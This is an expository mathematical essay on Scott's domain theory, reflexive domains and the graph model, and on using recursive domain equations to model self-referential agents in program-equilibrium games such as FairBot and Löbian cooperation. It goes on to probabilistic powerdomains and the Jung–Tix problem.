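An embedding eₙ places Dₙ inside Dₙ₊₁, and a projection pₙ goes back. De Jong (2024), in *Domain theory in univalent foundations I*, defines them as follows:

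- e₀(x) is the constant map with value x.
- p₀(f) = f(⊥)
- eₙ₊₁(f) = eₙ ∘ f ∘ pₙ
- pₙ₊₁(g) = pₙ ∘ g ∘ eₙ

So to apply a low-level function f to a higher-level input, one projects the input down, applies f and embeds the result. These maps satisfy

pₙ(eₙ(x)) = x and eₙ(pₙ(y)) ⊑ y

Embedding a point and then projecting it returns the original point. Projecting and then embedding may lose information, but it never introduces wrong information. For example, p₀ sends the identity map in D₁ to ⊥, and e₀ sends ⊥ to the constant map ⊥, which is below the identity. The inequality holds at this level because f is monotone, so f(⊥) ⊑ f(x) for every x.

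### Threads and self-application

A point of D∞ is an infinite sequence σ = (σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …), with σₙ in Dₙ, whose entries fit together:

pₙ(σₙ₊₁) = σₙ

Such a sequence is called a thread, and each entry refines the earlier ones. One thread is (⊥, id, id, id, …), where every entry after the first is the identity map on the previous level. Its entries fit together because pₙ₊₁ sends the identity to pₙ ∘ eₙ, which is again an identity.

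Let Pₙ be the map from D∞ to Dₙ that sends a thread σ to its entry σₙ. Let Eₙ be the map from Dₙ to D∞ that turns a point into a thread by projecting it to all lower levels and embedding it in all higher ones. Then Pₙ(Eₙ(x)) = x and Eₙ(Pₙ(σ)) ⊑ σ, as before. The points Eₙ(σₙ) increase with n, and their least upper bound is σ, so every thread is the limit of its finite-level approximations.

Application is now

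σ(τ) = ⊔ₙ Eₙ(σₙ₊₁(τₙ))

The entry σₙ₊₁ is a function on Dₙ and τₙ is a point of Dₙ, so each term is defined. Self-application is defined too, because σ(σ) applies σ₁ to σ₀, σ₂ to σ₁, and so on. The thread as a whole takes itself as input, but no function in this calculation does. If σ is (⊥, id, id, id, …), then σ(τ) = τ for every τ, so σ represents the identity map on D∞.

### Why the two spaces are isomorphic

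Let Φ(σ) be the map that takes τ to σ(τ). In the other direction, let Ψ turn a continuous map f from D∞ to itself into the thread with entries

Ψ(f)ₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∘ f ∘ Eₙ

and let p₀ supply entry 0. The entries of Ψ(f) record what f does to points of each finite level, with the results cut down to that level.

If we start from f and apply Ψ and then Φ, we get

Φ(Ψ(f)) = ⊔ₙ (Eₙ ∘ Pₙ) ∘ f ∘ (Eₙ ∘ Pₙ)

For an input τ, the approximations Eₙ(Pₙ(τ)) increase to τ. Because f is continuous, the values of f at these approximations increase to f(τ). The Eₙ ∘ Pₙ on the left replaces each value with its level-n approximation, and the results still increase to f(τ).

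If we start from a thread σ instead, entry n + 1 of Ψ(Φ(σ)) is

Pₙ ∘ (⊔ₘ Eₘ ∘ σₘ₊₁ ∘ Pₘ) ∘ Eₙ

Since Pₙ is continuous, we can apply it to each term before taking the least upper bound. For every m ≥ n, the mth term embeds a point of Dₙ in Dₘ, applies σₘ₊₁ and projects the result back to Dₙ. Because the entries of σ fit together, each of these terms equals σₙ₊₁, and so does their least upper bound.

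Φ and Ψ are therefore inverse to each other. Both are continuous, so D∞ is isomorphic to [D∞ → D∞]. Ericson formalized and checked Scott's version of the proof in the proof assistant Lean, and de Jong did the same in Agda for a version that uses neither the axiom of choice nor the law of excluded middle.

The argument fails for discontinuous maps. One such map returns ⊤ for every point at or above the thread (⊥, id, id, id, …) and ⊥ for every other point. It is monotone, but the finite-level approximations are all strictly below the thread, so the map returns ⊥ for each of them and ⊤ for their limit. Applying Ψ and then Φ gives a different map, which returns ⊥ for the thread itself. In terms of agents, D∞ has no agent that reacts to a perfect copier but not to agents that copy only up to some finite level.

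Cantor's theorem does not rule out the isomorphism because there are so few continuous maps from D∞ to itself. Each Dₙ is finite, so the finite levels contribute only countably many points to D∞. Every other point is a limit of these, so a continuous map is determined by its values at them. Each value is a sequence of entries from finite sets, so there are at most as many continuous maps as real numbers. The set of all functions from D∞ to itself, continuous or not, is still larger than D∞.

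### Least fixed points

By Lawvere's theorem, every continuous self-map of D∞ must have a fixed point, because every such map belongs to some point of D∞. A separate proof works for every dcpo D with a bottom element, whether or not D represents its own self-maps. Let f be a continuous map from D to D. Since ⊥ is below everything and f is monotone,

⊥ ⊑ f(⊥) ⊑ f(f(⊥)) ⊑ …

Let μ be the least upper bound of this chain. By continuity, f(μ) is the least upper bound of f(⊥), f(f(⊥)) and so on. This is the same chain without its first member, so f(μ) = μ. If x is any other fixed point, then ⊥ ⊑ x, and applying f repeatedly shows that every member of the chain is below x. So μ ⊑ x, and μ is the least fixed point.

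This is how Scott's theory gives meaning to recursive programs. Higuchi works through the factorial function, defined by F(0) = 1 and F(n + 1) = (n + 1) · F(n). The iteration starts with the function that gives no answer for any input. One pass through the equations adds an answer for 0, another adds an answer for 1, and the limit is the whole factorial function. Knaster and Tarski's theorem shows that monotone maps on a complete lattice also have least fixed points, but if the map is not continuous, the iteration may have to continue after infinitely many steps to reach one.

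Lawvere's proof picks out a fixed point in another way. In the lambda calculus, its agent for a map f is h = λx.f(x(x)), and the fixed point is h(h). The term that takes f to h(h) is Curry's paradoxical combinator, Y. Scott credits David Park with discovering in 1969 that Y(f) is the least fixed point of f in a wide class of models.

The resulting space depends on how each level is embedded in the next. Scott points out that when D₀ = {⊥, ⊤}, there is exactly one other way to project D₁ onto D₀, which is p₀(f) = f(⊤). The matching embedding sends ⊥ to the constant map ⊥ and ⊤ to the identity. The rest of the construction works as before, but the limit is a different space. Park showed that the least-fixed-point operator has quite different algebraic properties there.

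The identity map shows the difference. Its least fixed point is ⊥ in either space, and Lawvere's agent h is ω, so Y gives ω(ω). In the original space, ω(ω) = ⊥. In the alternative space, let t = E₀(⊤). Entry 1 of t is the identity map, so entry 0 of t(t) is ⊤, and therefore t ⊑ t(t). Since p₀ evaluates functions at ⊤ in this space, entry 0 of ω is entry 0 of ω(t) = t(t), which is ⊤. Hence t ⊑ ω, so t ⊑ t(t) ⊑ ω(ω), and ω(ω) is not ⊥. The agent ω does whatever the observed agent would do on observing itself. It could consistently give any answer when it meets a copy of itself, and its actual answer depends on a choice made at the lowest level of the construction.

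### What D∞ offers a theory of agents

Scott's method also works if D₀ is {⊥, 0, 1}, where 0 and 1 are actions and ⊥ means "no answer yet". Because P₀(E₀(x)) = x, D₀ is a retract of D∞. By the retract argument of the opening section, every continuous policy from D∞ to {⊥, 0, 1} then has an agent, so richness holds for continuous policies. This includes the contrarian's policy, although the contrarian still answers ⊥ when it observes itself.

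Probabilities are harder to include. Scott proved that every T₀ space (one in which open sets distinguish any two points) embeds in a space like D∞ for some choice of D₀. This includes the interval [0, 1] with its usual topology. However, every continuous map g from D∞ to [0, 1] is constant. If g(x) differed from g(⊥) for some x, some open interval around g(⊥) would exclude g(x). But the points that g sends into this interval form an open set containing ⊥, and any open set containing ⊥ also contains everything above ⊥, including x. So [0, 1] is never a retract of such a space, and an agent in D∞ whose outputs are exact probabilities with the usual topology must give the same output for every input. An approach based on Scott's spaces has to replace [0, 1] with an ordered space that also contains incomplete probabilities.

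### The graph model

A second reflexive domain can be built without a sequence of levels. Its points are the sets of natural numbers, and x ⊑ y means that x is a subset of y. The bottom element is the empty set, and the least upper bound of a directed family is its union. Gordon Plotkin found this model in 1972. Scott rediscovered it in 1973 and developed it in *Data Types as Lattices* (1976). The same operations had already appeared twice in the theory of computable functions, but nobody had identified them as a model of the lambda calculus.

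The model treats a set of numbers as a list of instructions. Each instruction consists of a finite set u and a number n, and means "output n once the input contains all of u". To store an instruction as one number, first turn u into the number c that is the sum of 2ⁱ for each i in u. Then combine c and n into

(c + n)(c + n + 1)/2 + n

In Higuchi's example, the instruction "output 4 whatever the input" has c = 0 and becomes 14. The instruction "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2" has c = 2 + 4 = 6 and becomes 98. The set {14, 98} then acts as follows:

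| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| ∅ | {4} |
| {1} | {4} |
| {1, 2} | {4, 7} |
| {1, 2, 9} | {4, 7} |

It can also take itself as input. Since {14, 98} contains neither 1 nor 2, the output is {4}.

Formally, a(b) is the set of all n such that a contains the instruction (u, n) for some finite subset u of b. This operation is continuous because each number in the output depends on finitely many instructions and inputs. Conversely, let f be any continuous map from sets to sets, and let s(f) be the set of all instructions (u, n) such that n is in f(u). Any set b is the union of its finite subsets, so by continuity f(b) is the union of the sets f(u) over all finite subsets u of b. Applying s(f) to b gives the same union, so every continuous map has a set that represents it.

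The representation is not unique. The sets {14} and {14, 19} both give the output {4} on every input, since 19 encodes the redundant instruction "output 4 once the input contains 0". The function space is therefore a retract of the space of sets, but s and application are not inverses. Applying s to the map that a set a represents gives a together with every redundant instruction. This is enough for a theory of agents, which requires only a surjection.

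The graph model also makes the link to computation easy to see. Suppose one machine lists the members of a and another lists the members of b, perhaps without end. A third machine can then list a(b) by printing n whenever an instruction (u, n) has appeared in the list of a and every member of u has appeared in the list of b. So the sets that some machine can list are closed under application. Most sets of numbers cannot be listed by any machine, and even when one can, a machine may have no way to determine that a number is missing from it, so an agent that waits for the number to appear could wait forever.

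### Reflexive objects and models of the lambda calculus

D∞ and the graph model share a structure that makes sense in any cartesian closed category. nLab's *reflexive object* defines a reflexive object as an object U with two permitted maps

app : U → U^U and lam : U^U → U

such that app(lam(f)) = f for every f. In other words, U^U is a retract of U. The map app turns a point into the function that it represents, and lam chooses a point to represent each function. To interpret the lambda calculus, one reads t(u) as app(t)(u), and λx.t as lam of the function that takes x to t. The equation app(lam(f)) = f then yields the rule β.

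If lam(app(u)) = u also holds, then U and U^U are isomorphic and the model satisfies the rule η, by which λx.t(x) equals t when x does not occur in t. Under this rule, two terms with the same behavior are equal. D∞ satisfies η, but the graph model does not, because {14} and {14, 19} are different sets that behave alike.

Every reflexive object gives a model of the lambda calculus. In another 1980 paper, *Relating theories of the λ-calculus*, Scott proved a converse, that every lambda theory is represented by a reflexive object in some cartesian closed category. A lambda theory is a set of equations between terms that includes β and is closed under the usual rules for equality. The proof, which nLab outlines, builds a category from the theory. Its objects are the closed terms A (terms without free variables) for which the theory proves A = A ∘ A. A map from A to B is a closed term f for which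 the theory proves f = B ∘ f ∘ A, and provably equal terms count as the same map. This category is cartesian closed. The identity term λx.x is one of its objects, and every object is a retract of it, including its own function space. The identity term is therefore a reflexive object, and it represents the original theory.

This category consists of the terms themselves, so it does not explain the theory in terms of anything more familiar. *What is a Model of the Linear Lambda Calculus?* (2026) describes the construction as essentially artificial and notes that it is still unknown whether reflexive objects in naturally occurring cartesian closed categories can provide the models. The paper also proves a version of Scott's theorem for the linear lambda calculus, in which a function uses its input exactly once. That calculus has no term λx.x(x), which would have to copy x, and it also lacks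 the term h in Lawvere's diagonal argument.

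## Spaces of agents built by Scott's method

The points of D∞ turn agents into other agents, so one still has to extract an action from the result. It is more direct to ask for a space D in which every agent is a policy with outputs in some domain E:

D ≅ [D → E]

*The Category-Theoretic Solution of Recursive Domain Equations* (Smyth and Plotkin, 1982) turned Scott's construction into a general method for solving equations of the form X ≅ F(X), where F builds one space from another. One of its examples is D ≅ At + [D → D], in which each point is either a function or an atom, such as a number.

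### Solving an equation for a space

The natural numbers solve a simple equation of this kind, N ≅ 1 + N, which is the opening example in Topos Institute's *Recursive Types via Domain Theory* (2023). The equation requires N to be a copy of itself plus one extra element. Starting from the empty set and adding one element at a time gives sets of size 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each set is contained in the next, and their union is the set of natural numbers.

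Smyth and Plotkin treat this as a least fixed point, with spaces in place of points. The empty set corresponds to ⊥, a map from one space to the next corresponds to ⊑, and the union corresponds to the least upper bound. If F preserves the union, the union solves the equation and is the smallest solution, meaning that it has exactly one structure-preserving map to any other solution.

This method fails for D ≅ [D → E] because D is on the left of the arrow. Suppose a space X of agents grows into a larger space X′, with a map e from X to X′. A policy g for X′ gives a policy g ∘ e for X, which ignores the new agents. But the method needs a map from policies for X to policies for X′, and a policy for X does not determine what to do on observing a new agent. Each application of F reverses the direction of the maps, so the stages do not form a chain.

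The embedding-projection pairs of the previous section solve this problem. If there is also a projection p from X′ to X, a policy f for X extends to the policy f ∘ p, which treats each new agent like its approximation in X. The two operations on policies form another such pair:

(f ∘ p) ∘ e = f and (g ∘ e) ∘ p ⊑ g

The equation holds because p ∘ e is the identity, and the inequality holds because e ∘ p lies below the identity and g is monotone. All the embeddings now point the same way, so the stages form a chain.

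One can build the limit of this chain from the embeddings, by adding points at each stage, or from the projections, as the space of threads. Scott had noticed that both give the same space, and Smyth and Plotkin proved this in a very general form. They also proved that F preserves the limit if F respects the order on maps and the limits of increasing sequences of maps. The function-space construction on domains has both properties.

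Smyth and Plotkin observe that D ≅ At + [D → D] has no solution when D is a plain set and [D → D] is the set of partial functions on it, apart from trivial choices of At, because the function space is too large. Partial functions have a natural order, since one can extend another, but a plain set of them does not keep this order.

The solution also depends on the starting point. If we start with a single point when solving D ≅ [D → D], every later stage also has a single point, so Scott had to start with a larger domain. Smyth and Plotkin show that D∞ is the smallest solution above the chosen start. For D ≅ [D → E], a single point is enough because E supplies the outputs.

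### Agents with two actions

Let E be {⊥, 0, 1}, and let D₀ be the one-point space. Then D₁ = [D₀ → E] has three elements, which are agents that observe nothing and answer ⊥, 0 or 1. The next stage, D₂ = [D₁ → E], consists of the 11 monotone maps from {⊥, 0, 1} to itself:

| Observes ⊥ | Observes 0 | Observes 1 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | Never answers |
| ⊥ | 0 | ⊥ | Plays 0 against 0 only |
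| ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | Plays 1 against 0 only |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 | Plays 0 against 1 only |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 | Plays 1 against 1 only |
| ⊥ | 0 | 0 | Plays 0 once the other agent answers |
| ⊥ | 1 | 1 | Plays 1 once the other agent answers |
| ⊥ | 0 | 1 | Copies |
| ⊥ | 1 | 0 | Does the opposite |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Plays 0 without waiting |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Plays 1 without waiting |

By direct calculation, D₃ has 397 elements and D₄ has more than 43 million.

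In the limit D, every continuous policy from D to E belongs to exactly one agent, so D is rich. Two programs that always behave alike correspond to the same point of D, so an agent can respond to another agent's behavior but not to how its program is written. This excludes programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBots. The loss is small, since two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs in a trivial detail.

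D is also computable in principle. Smyth and Plotkin outline a theory in which the smallest solution of an equation is computable if F is. Here every stage is finite, and a program can list the elements of each stage and the maps between stages. An agent is computable if a program can list its approximations in D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. Given two such agents a and b, another program can compute a(b). It prints the answer if there is one and runs forever if a(b) is ⊥. As in D∞, most points of D are not computable.

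D also contains the contrarian, which has the policy k(x) = 1 − x(x) and, as in D∞, answers ⊥ when it observes itself. Its approximation in D₂ is the "does the opposite" row of the table. UnfairBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does to it, has the same approximation in D₂, and the two agents first differ in D₄. They respond differently, for example, to an agent x that plays 1 against any agent whose approximation in D₂ is this row and otherwise gives no answer. UnfairBot plays 0 against x because x plays 1 against UnfairBot, while the contrarian gives no answer because x gives none when x observes itself.

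### Probabilities as intervals

The previous section showed that [0, 1] with its usual topology does not work as the set of outputs for Scott's spaces. We can replace it with the interval domain, whose points are the closed intervals [a, b] inside [0, 1]. The interval [a, b] means that the probability of playing 1 is at least a and at most b. A narrower interval carries more information, so ⊥ is [0, 1]. An exact probability p is the interval [p, p]. The least upper bound of a sequence of nested intervals is their intersection.

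Bauer and Hanson (2026), in *The Countable Reals*, use the same domain to assign an interval to every program, whether or not it computes a number. They start with [0, 1] and narrow it each time the program produces another approximation, skipping any approximation that contradicts the earlier ones. A program that computes x ends up with [x, x], and one that stops producing approximations may be left with a wider interval.

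For a randomizing program that may fail to halt, the lower end of the interval is the probability that it answers 1, and the upper end is 1 minus the probability that it answers 0. The width of the interval is the probability that the program never answers.

A continuous response f from [0, 1] to [0, 1] extends to intervals by sending [a, b] to the set of all values f(p) with p in [a, b], which is again an interval. If an agent's policy on observing an agent x is to apply f to x(x), then its answer on observing itself is the least fixed point of the extended f. We can calculate this by starting from [0, 1] and applying the extended f repeatedly.

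Take f(p) = 1 − p/2. An agent can respond in this way by tossing a fair coin, playing 1 on heads, and simulating x on itself and doing the opposite on tails. The table compares it with the contrarian:

| Step | Response 1 − p/2 | Response 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0.5, 0.75] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0.625, 0.75] | [0, 1] |
| 4 | [0.625, 0.6875] | [0, 1] |
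| Limit | 2/3 | [0, 1] |

The response 1 − p/2 halves the width of the interval at every step, so the agent plays 1 with probability exactly 2/3. The response 1 − p leaves the width unchanged, so its least fixed point is [0, 1], although the exact probability 1/2 and every other interval centered on 1/2 are also fixed points. The contrarian therefore still gives no answer, even though it can randomize and a consistent answer exists.

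A little noise is enough to produce one. If the contrarian ignores what it observes 1% of the time and tosses a fair coin instead, each step multiplies the width by 0.99, and the limit is exactly 1/2. But convergence is slow, and the width takes 459 steps to fall below 0.01.

### Agents that copy each other

In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Each does better by taking the dollar, whatever the other does, but both get more if both give than if both take. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, an obvious strategy is to run the opponent's program and copy its choice. Barasz and colleagues point out that two programs using this strategy would simulate each other without end.

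Let 1 stand for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and let c be the simulating FairBot, with the policy c(x) = x(c). When c meets itself, the equation becomes c(c) = c(c), which is consistent with mutual cooperation, mutual defection and ⊥. In D, the value of c(c) is ⊥, because the first approximation is ⊥ and each later one equals the one before it. In the interval domain, the value is [0, 1].

The program cannot avoid this by defecting whenever its simulation never ends, because a policy that maps ⊥ to 0 and 1 to 1 would not be monotone.

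More careful agents have the same problem. Suppose an agent r cooperates with x if x both cooperates with r and defects against an unconditional defector, and r defects if x fails either test. Then r defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails the second test, and against an unconditional defector, which fails the first. A copy of r passes the second test, so the first test alone determines the result. This leaves the equation r(r) = r(r), so r gives no answer.

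D has an agent for every continuous policy, and machines can run the computable ones, but there may be no answer when two agents each make their action depend on the other's. This is a serious weakness in D as a model of embedded agents. An embedded agent most needs an answer in these cases, since it could model an unconditional agent without any theory of mutual prediction.

Noise also helps when programs simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on a program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, some simulation eventually cooperates outright, which ends the regress. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p.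 With ε = 0.1, applying this rule repeatedly in the interval domain narrows [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], [0.19, 1], [0.271, 1] and so on. The limit is exactly 1, so the two programs are certain to cooperate, after nine nested simulations on average.

This does not extend directly to three players. If each program has to simulate both of the others, Cooper and colleagues note, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and the number can grow without limit. We can work out how often this happens when each program cooperates only if both of the others do. The lower end q of the interval is then the least solution of

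q = ε + (1 − ε)q²

which is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half. For ε = 0.1 the answer is [1/9, 1], so the programs cooperate with probability 1/9 and run forever with probability 8/9.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix the depth of the simulations in advance. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can still cooperate in some games with three or more players, but they cannot reach every outcome that CliqueBot-style programs can enforce.

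### Cooperation through proofs

Barasz and colleagues replace the simulation with a search for a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, even though the setup looks as circular as simulation because each searches for a proof about the other.

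Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and write □P for "PA proves P". PA proves □P → P because FairBot is defined to find a proof of P if there is one, and then cooperate. Löb's theorem of 1955 implies that whenever PA proves □P → P, it also proves P. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself, and FairBot finds the proof.

Löb's theorem has a diagonal proof of its own. One can construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P.

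1. If PA proves L, it proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L, so it proves P. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □L → □P.
2. Together with □P → P, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. It therefore proves □L, and P follows.

We can compare proof with simulation using two programs, H and S, that either cooperate or run forever. H runs its opponent on H and cooperates if the opponent does, so it cooperates with exactly the programs that cooperate with it. S searches for a PA proof that its opponent cooperates with S, and cooperates if it finds one. Whenever a program halts with some output, writing out the computation step by step gives a PA proof that it does. So if everything PA proves about programs is true, S also cooperates with exactly the programs that cooperate with it.

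H and S follow the same rule, but when each meets itself, H runs forever and S cooperates by Löb's theorem. S's proof does not have to follow the computation step by step, so S can reach a conclusion about a search still under way. In D, only one agent follows the rule, and like H, it gets ⊥ when it observes itself.

FairBot's success depends on which statement it tries to prove. Oesterheld explains to Filan that the argument would work equally well with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Programs that defect if they can prove that the opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise, defect against each other. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy.

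Barasz and colleagues study a class of such agents, whose actions depend only on what PA can prove about their opponents' actions. In this setting the equations always have exactly one solution. One of these agents, PrudentBot, is a proof-based relative of r. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against unconditional cooperators, and never cooperates with an agent that defects against it.

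A proof-based UnfairBot always gives a definite answer, but it doesn't always do the opposite of what its opponent does. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise defects. If PA proved that UnfairBot defects against itself, UnfairBot would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and UnfairBot defects against itself. It does the same as its opponent because it reacts only to defection that PA can prove.

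These agents are not computable as stated, since a program cannot in general establish that no proof exists. A program can instead search all proofs up to some fixed length, and Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case in 2019. The programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. But a program with such a limit has no counterpart in D, because it may treat two opponents differently even though they behave alike, if one is harder to reason about.

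Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that proof searches may be intractably long and that real agents rarely have perfect access to each other's code. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, though one can still run the network. Agents do not all have to use the same method. Oesterheld's program, which has some chance of cooperating outright, also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

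### Choosing a more definite fixed point

We could try to keep D and replace the least fixed point with an exact one wherever one exists. For the contrarian, whose response is 1 − p, this would give 1/2. Responses close to 1 − p have fixed points close to 1/2, so small changes to the contrarian's response would move the chosen point only slightly.

Every probability is a fixed point of the copying response f(p) = p. The response 0.99p has only the fixed point 0, and 0.99p + 0.01 has only the fixed point 1. If we replace 0.99 with 0.999, 0.9999 and so on, and 0.01 with 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, both responces come as close to copying as we like, but their fixed points stay at 0 and 1. A continuous rule that assigned an exact probability to copying would have to assign nearly the same probability to both responses when they are close enough to copying, but an exact rule must assign 0 to one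 and 1 to the other. So no continuous rule can give an exact answer for every response. Any agent whose policy needs a rule that does so has a discontinuous policy, which D does not contain.

This problem arises in a more ambitious model in Nisan's post *My take on higher-order game theory*. Agents of order 0 are plain actions, and each agent of a higher order responds to a probability distribution over agents of the order below. When two agents of the same order meet, their beliefs about each other must be consistent with how both respond, so those beliefs must be a fixed point. An agent of order 1 that always plays a best response reaches a Nash equilibrium against itself, meaning that neither copy could gain by changing its strategy alone. If there are several fixed points, Nisan scores an agent by its expected payoff at the worst of them.

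Nisan expects the standard constructions of domain theory to yield agents of infinite order, but leaves the details open. Nisan wants fixed points that are maximal, and so as definite as possible, and suggests that Kakutani's generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem might supply them. But an agent that reasons about how others will play has to calculate fixed points itself, and Nisan is not sure it can do this continuously. Nisan suggests that such an agent might need a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle and randomizes when a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

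## Adding probability and distance to self-referential equations, 1989 to 2021

The agents of the previous section observe one known agent at a time. An embedded agent is usually unsure which agent it faces, so its policy should respond to a probability distribution over agents, as in Nisan's model. If V(D) is the space of distributions over D, and I is the interval domain, the equation becomes

D ≅ [V(D) → I]

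To solve it by Scott's method, we need a definition of V(D) that makes it an ordered space with limits.

### Distributions as partial information

Jones and Plotkin (1989), in *A probabilistic powerdomain of evaluations*, assign probabilities only to the open sets of D, which resemble properties that one can confirm from partial information. A valuation μ gives each open set U a number μ(U) between 0 and 1, such that

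- μ(∅) = 0
- μ(U) ≤ μ(W) whenever U is a subset of W
- μ(U) + μ(W) = μ(U ∪ W) + μ(U ∩ W)

and μ also preserves the limits of directed families of open sets. The probabilistic powerdomain V(D) is the space of all valuations on D, where μ ⊑ ν means that μ(U) ≤ ν(U) for every open U. Some versions require the total mass μ(D) to be 1, as we do in the equation above, and others allow it to be smaller.

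Suppose a program answers 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.2, and has not answered yet with probability 0.5. Its valuation on {⊥, 0, 1} gives 0.3 to {1}, 0.2 to {0}, 0.5 to {0, 1} and 1 to the whole space. If the program then answers 1 in a fifth of the unfinished cases, a mass of 0.1 moves from ⊥ to 1. No open set loses mass, so the new valuation is above the old one. In the interval domain, the program has gone from [0.3, 0.8] to [0.4, 0.8]. The two descriptions always match, so the interval domain is the probabilistic powerdomain of {⊥, 0, 1}, restricted to valuations with total mass 1.

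Claire Jones also proved that if μ and ν each consist of finitely many point masses, then μ ⊑ ν exactly when one can turn μ into ν by moving mass upward and adding new mass.

Jones and Plotkin show that recursive equations involving V have solutions, so a suitable D exists. If we start with a single agent, there is only one distribution over agents, so the next stage is I itself. The stage after that contains policies that respond to distributions over intervals. In the limit, every continuous policy toward distributions over agents belongs to some agent.

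This includes a contrarian. Given a distribution over agents x, the contrarian averages x(x), the answer x gives when it is certain that it faces itself, and subtracts the result from 1. If the contrarian is certain that it faces itself, it still answers [0, 1]. The new equation lets agents be uncertain about each other, but it does not make their answers more definite.

### The Jung–Tix problem

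A space is easier to work with if simpler points approximate all of its points. A point x is way below y if every directed set whose limit is at or above y has a member at or above x. For example, [0.2, 0.9] is way below [0.3, 0.8], because any sequence of intervals that narrows to [0.3, 0.8] gets inside [0.2, 0.9] after finitely many steps. A dcpo is continuous if every point is the limit of the points way below it. Jones proved that V(D) is continuous if D is, and that valuations with finitely many point masses approximate the rest.

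The function space of two continuous dcpos is not always continuous. In *The Troublesome Probabilistic Powerdomain*, Jung and Tix (1998) asked whether some class of continuous dcpos is closed under both function spaces and V. They found it "annoying and almost embarrassing" that nobody knew.

Many classes that support function spaces fail because V destroys least upper bounds. Jung and Tix give an example of Jones's with three points, where a and b are both below c. We can take these points from the table of agents with two actions in the previous section:

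- a plays 0 against 0 only
- b plays 1 against 1 only
- c copies, so it does both

Suppose we learn that an agent plays 0 against 0 with probability at least one half, and that it plays 1 against 1 with probability at least one half. This holds if the agent is a copier with probability one half and we know nothing about it otherwise. It also holds if the agent is *a* with probability one half and *b* with probability one half. Both valuations contain everything we have learned, but neither is below the other, and no valuation below both contains it all. The information therefore has no least upper bound.

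This left two candidate classes, RB-domains and FS-domains. In an RB-domain, continuous maps with finitely many values approximate the identity map from below. In an FS-domain, the approximating maps f may have infinitely many values, but each has a finite set M such that for every x, some m in M satisfies f(x) ⊑ m ⊑ x.

Researchers had thought that RB-domains solved the problem, but Jung and Tix found an error in the published proof. The proof rounds each point mass down to a multiple of 1/n. If n = 10, a mass of 0.12 at ⊥ rounds to 0.1, but if half of it moves up to ⊤, the two masses of 0.06 both round to 0. Raising the input has lowered the output, so the map is not monotone. Jung and Tix repaired the argument for finite trees and proved that V takes finite upside-down trees to FS-domains, but neither method extended to all finite ordered sets.

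In *QRB-Domains and the Probabilistic Powerdomain*, Goubault-Larrecq (2012) named the problem and found a larger class of domains that is closed under V but not under function spaces. The problem stayed open until 2026.

### How the problem stands in 2026

Chen, Kou and Lyu solved this problem in August 2026 in *Finite-valuation approximable structures*, shortly after proving that RB-domains are not closed under V. They first show that V(P) is an FS-domain for every finite ordered set P, then use these spaces to define a class of domains called ωFVA. A domain D belongs to ωFVA if its identity map is the limit of an increasing sequence of maps that each go from D to some V(P) and back. The class is closed under V and function spaces.

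Two months later, Xi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Powerdomains of Pointed FS-Domains Are FS-Domains*, proved that V preserves the whole class of FS-domains with a bottom element. Their proof must handle the same difficulty as the failed rounding argument. It divides the domain into finitely many regions and scales down the mass in each. When mass moves up into a region with a smaller scaling factor, the output would lose mass, so the construction adds some back at a fixed point chosen for the lower region. The additions are small enough that the output stays below the input.

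Function spaces between FS-domains with a bottom element were already known to be FS-domains, so every stage in the construction of D ≅ [V(D) → I] is an FS-domain. The class of FS-domains is also strictly larger than the class of RB-domains, settling a question Jung and Tix had left open. Disks in the plane, with smaller disks carrying more information, form an FS-domain, and *Scott Function Spaces under One-Sided FS Assumptions* (2026) reports a proof by Chen, Kou and Lyu that this domain is not an RB-domain.

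The problem was less serious for programming languages than its reputation suggested. Goubault-Larrecq, Jia and Théron (2021), in *A Domain-Theoretic Approach to Statistical Programming Languages*, point out that the class of all dcpos, continuous or not, is closed under both V and function spaces. But the standard proof that the order of two independent random draws does not matter requires continuity. An agent that draws two possible opponents from its beliefs needs the order not to matter. Goubault-Larrecq and colleagues recover this property by keeping only the valuations that can be built up from point masses by taking limits.

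Other researchers changed the setting. A quasi-Borel space specifies which functions from the real line into it count as random elements, instead of which of its subsets have probabilities. Quasi-Borel predomains add an order to these spaces, and they support higher-order functions, recursion and continuous distributions. Chen and colleagues also list probabilistic coherence spaces and a category whose points are random variables. These approaches work for their purposes but leave Jung and Tix's question open.

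### Sets of probability distributions

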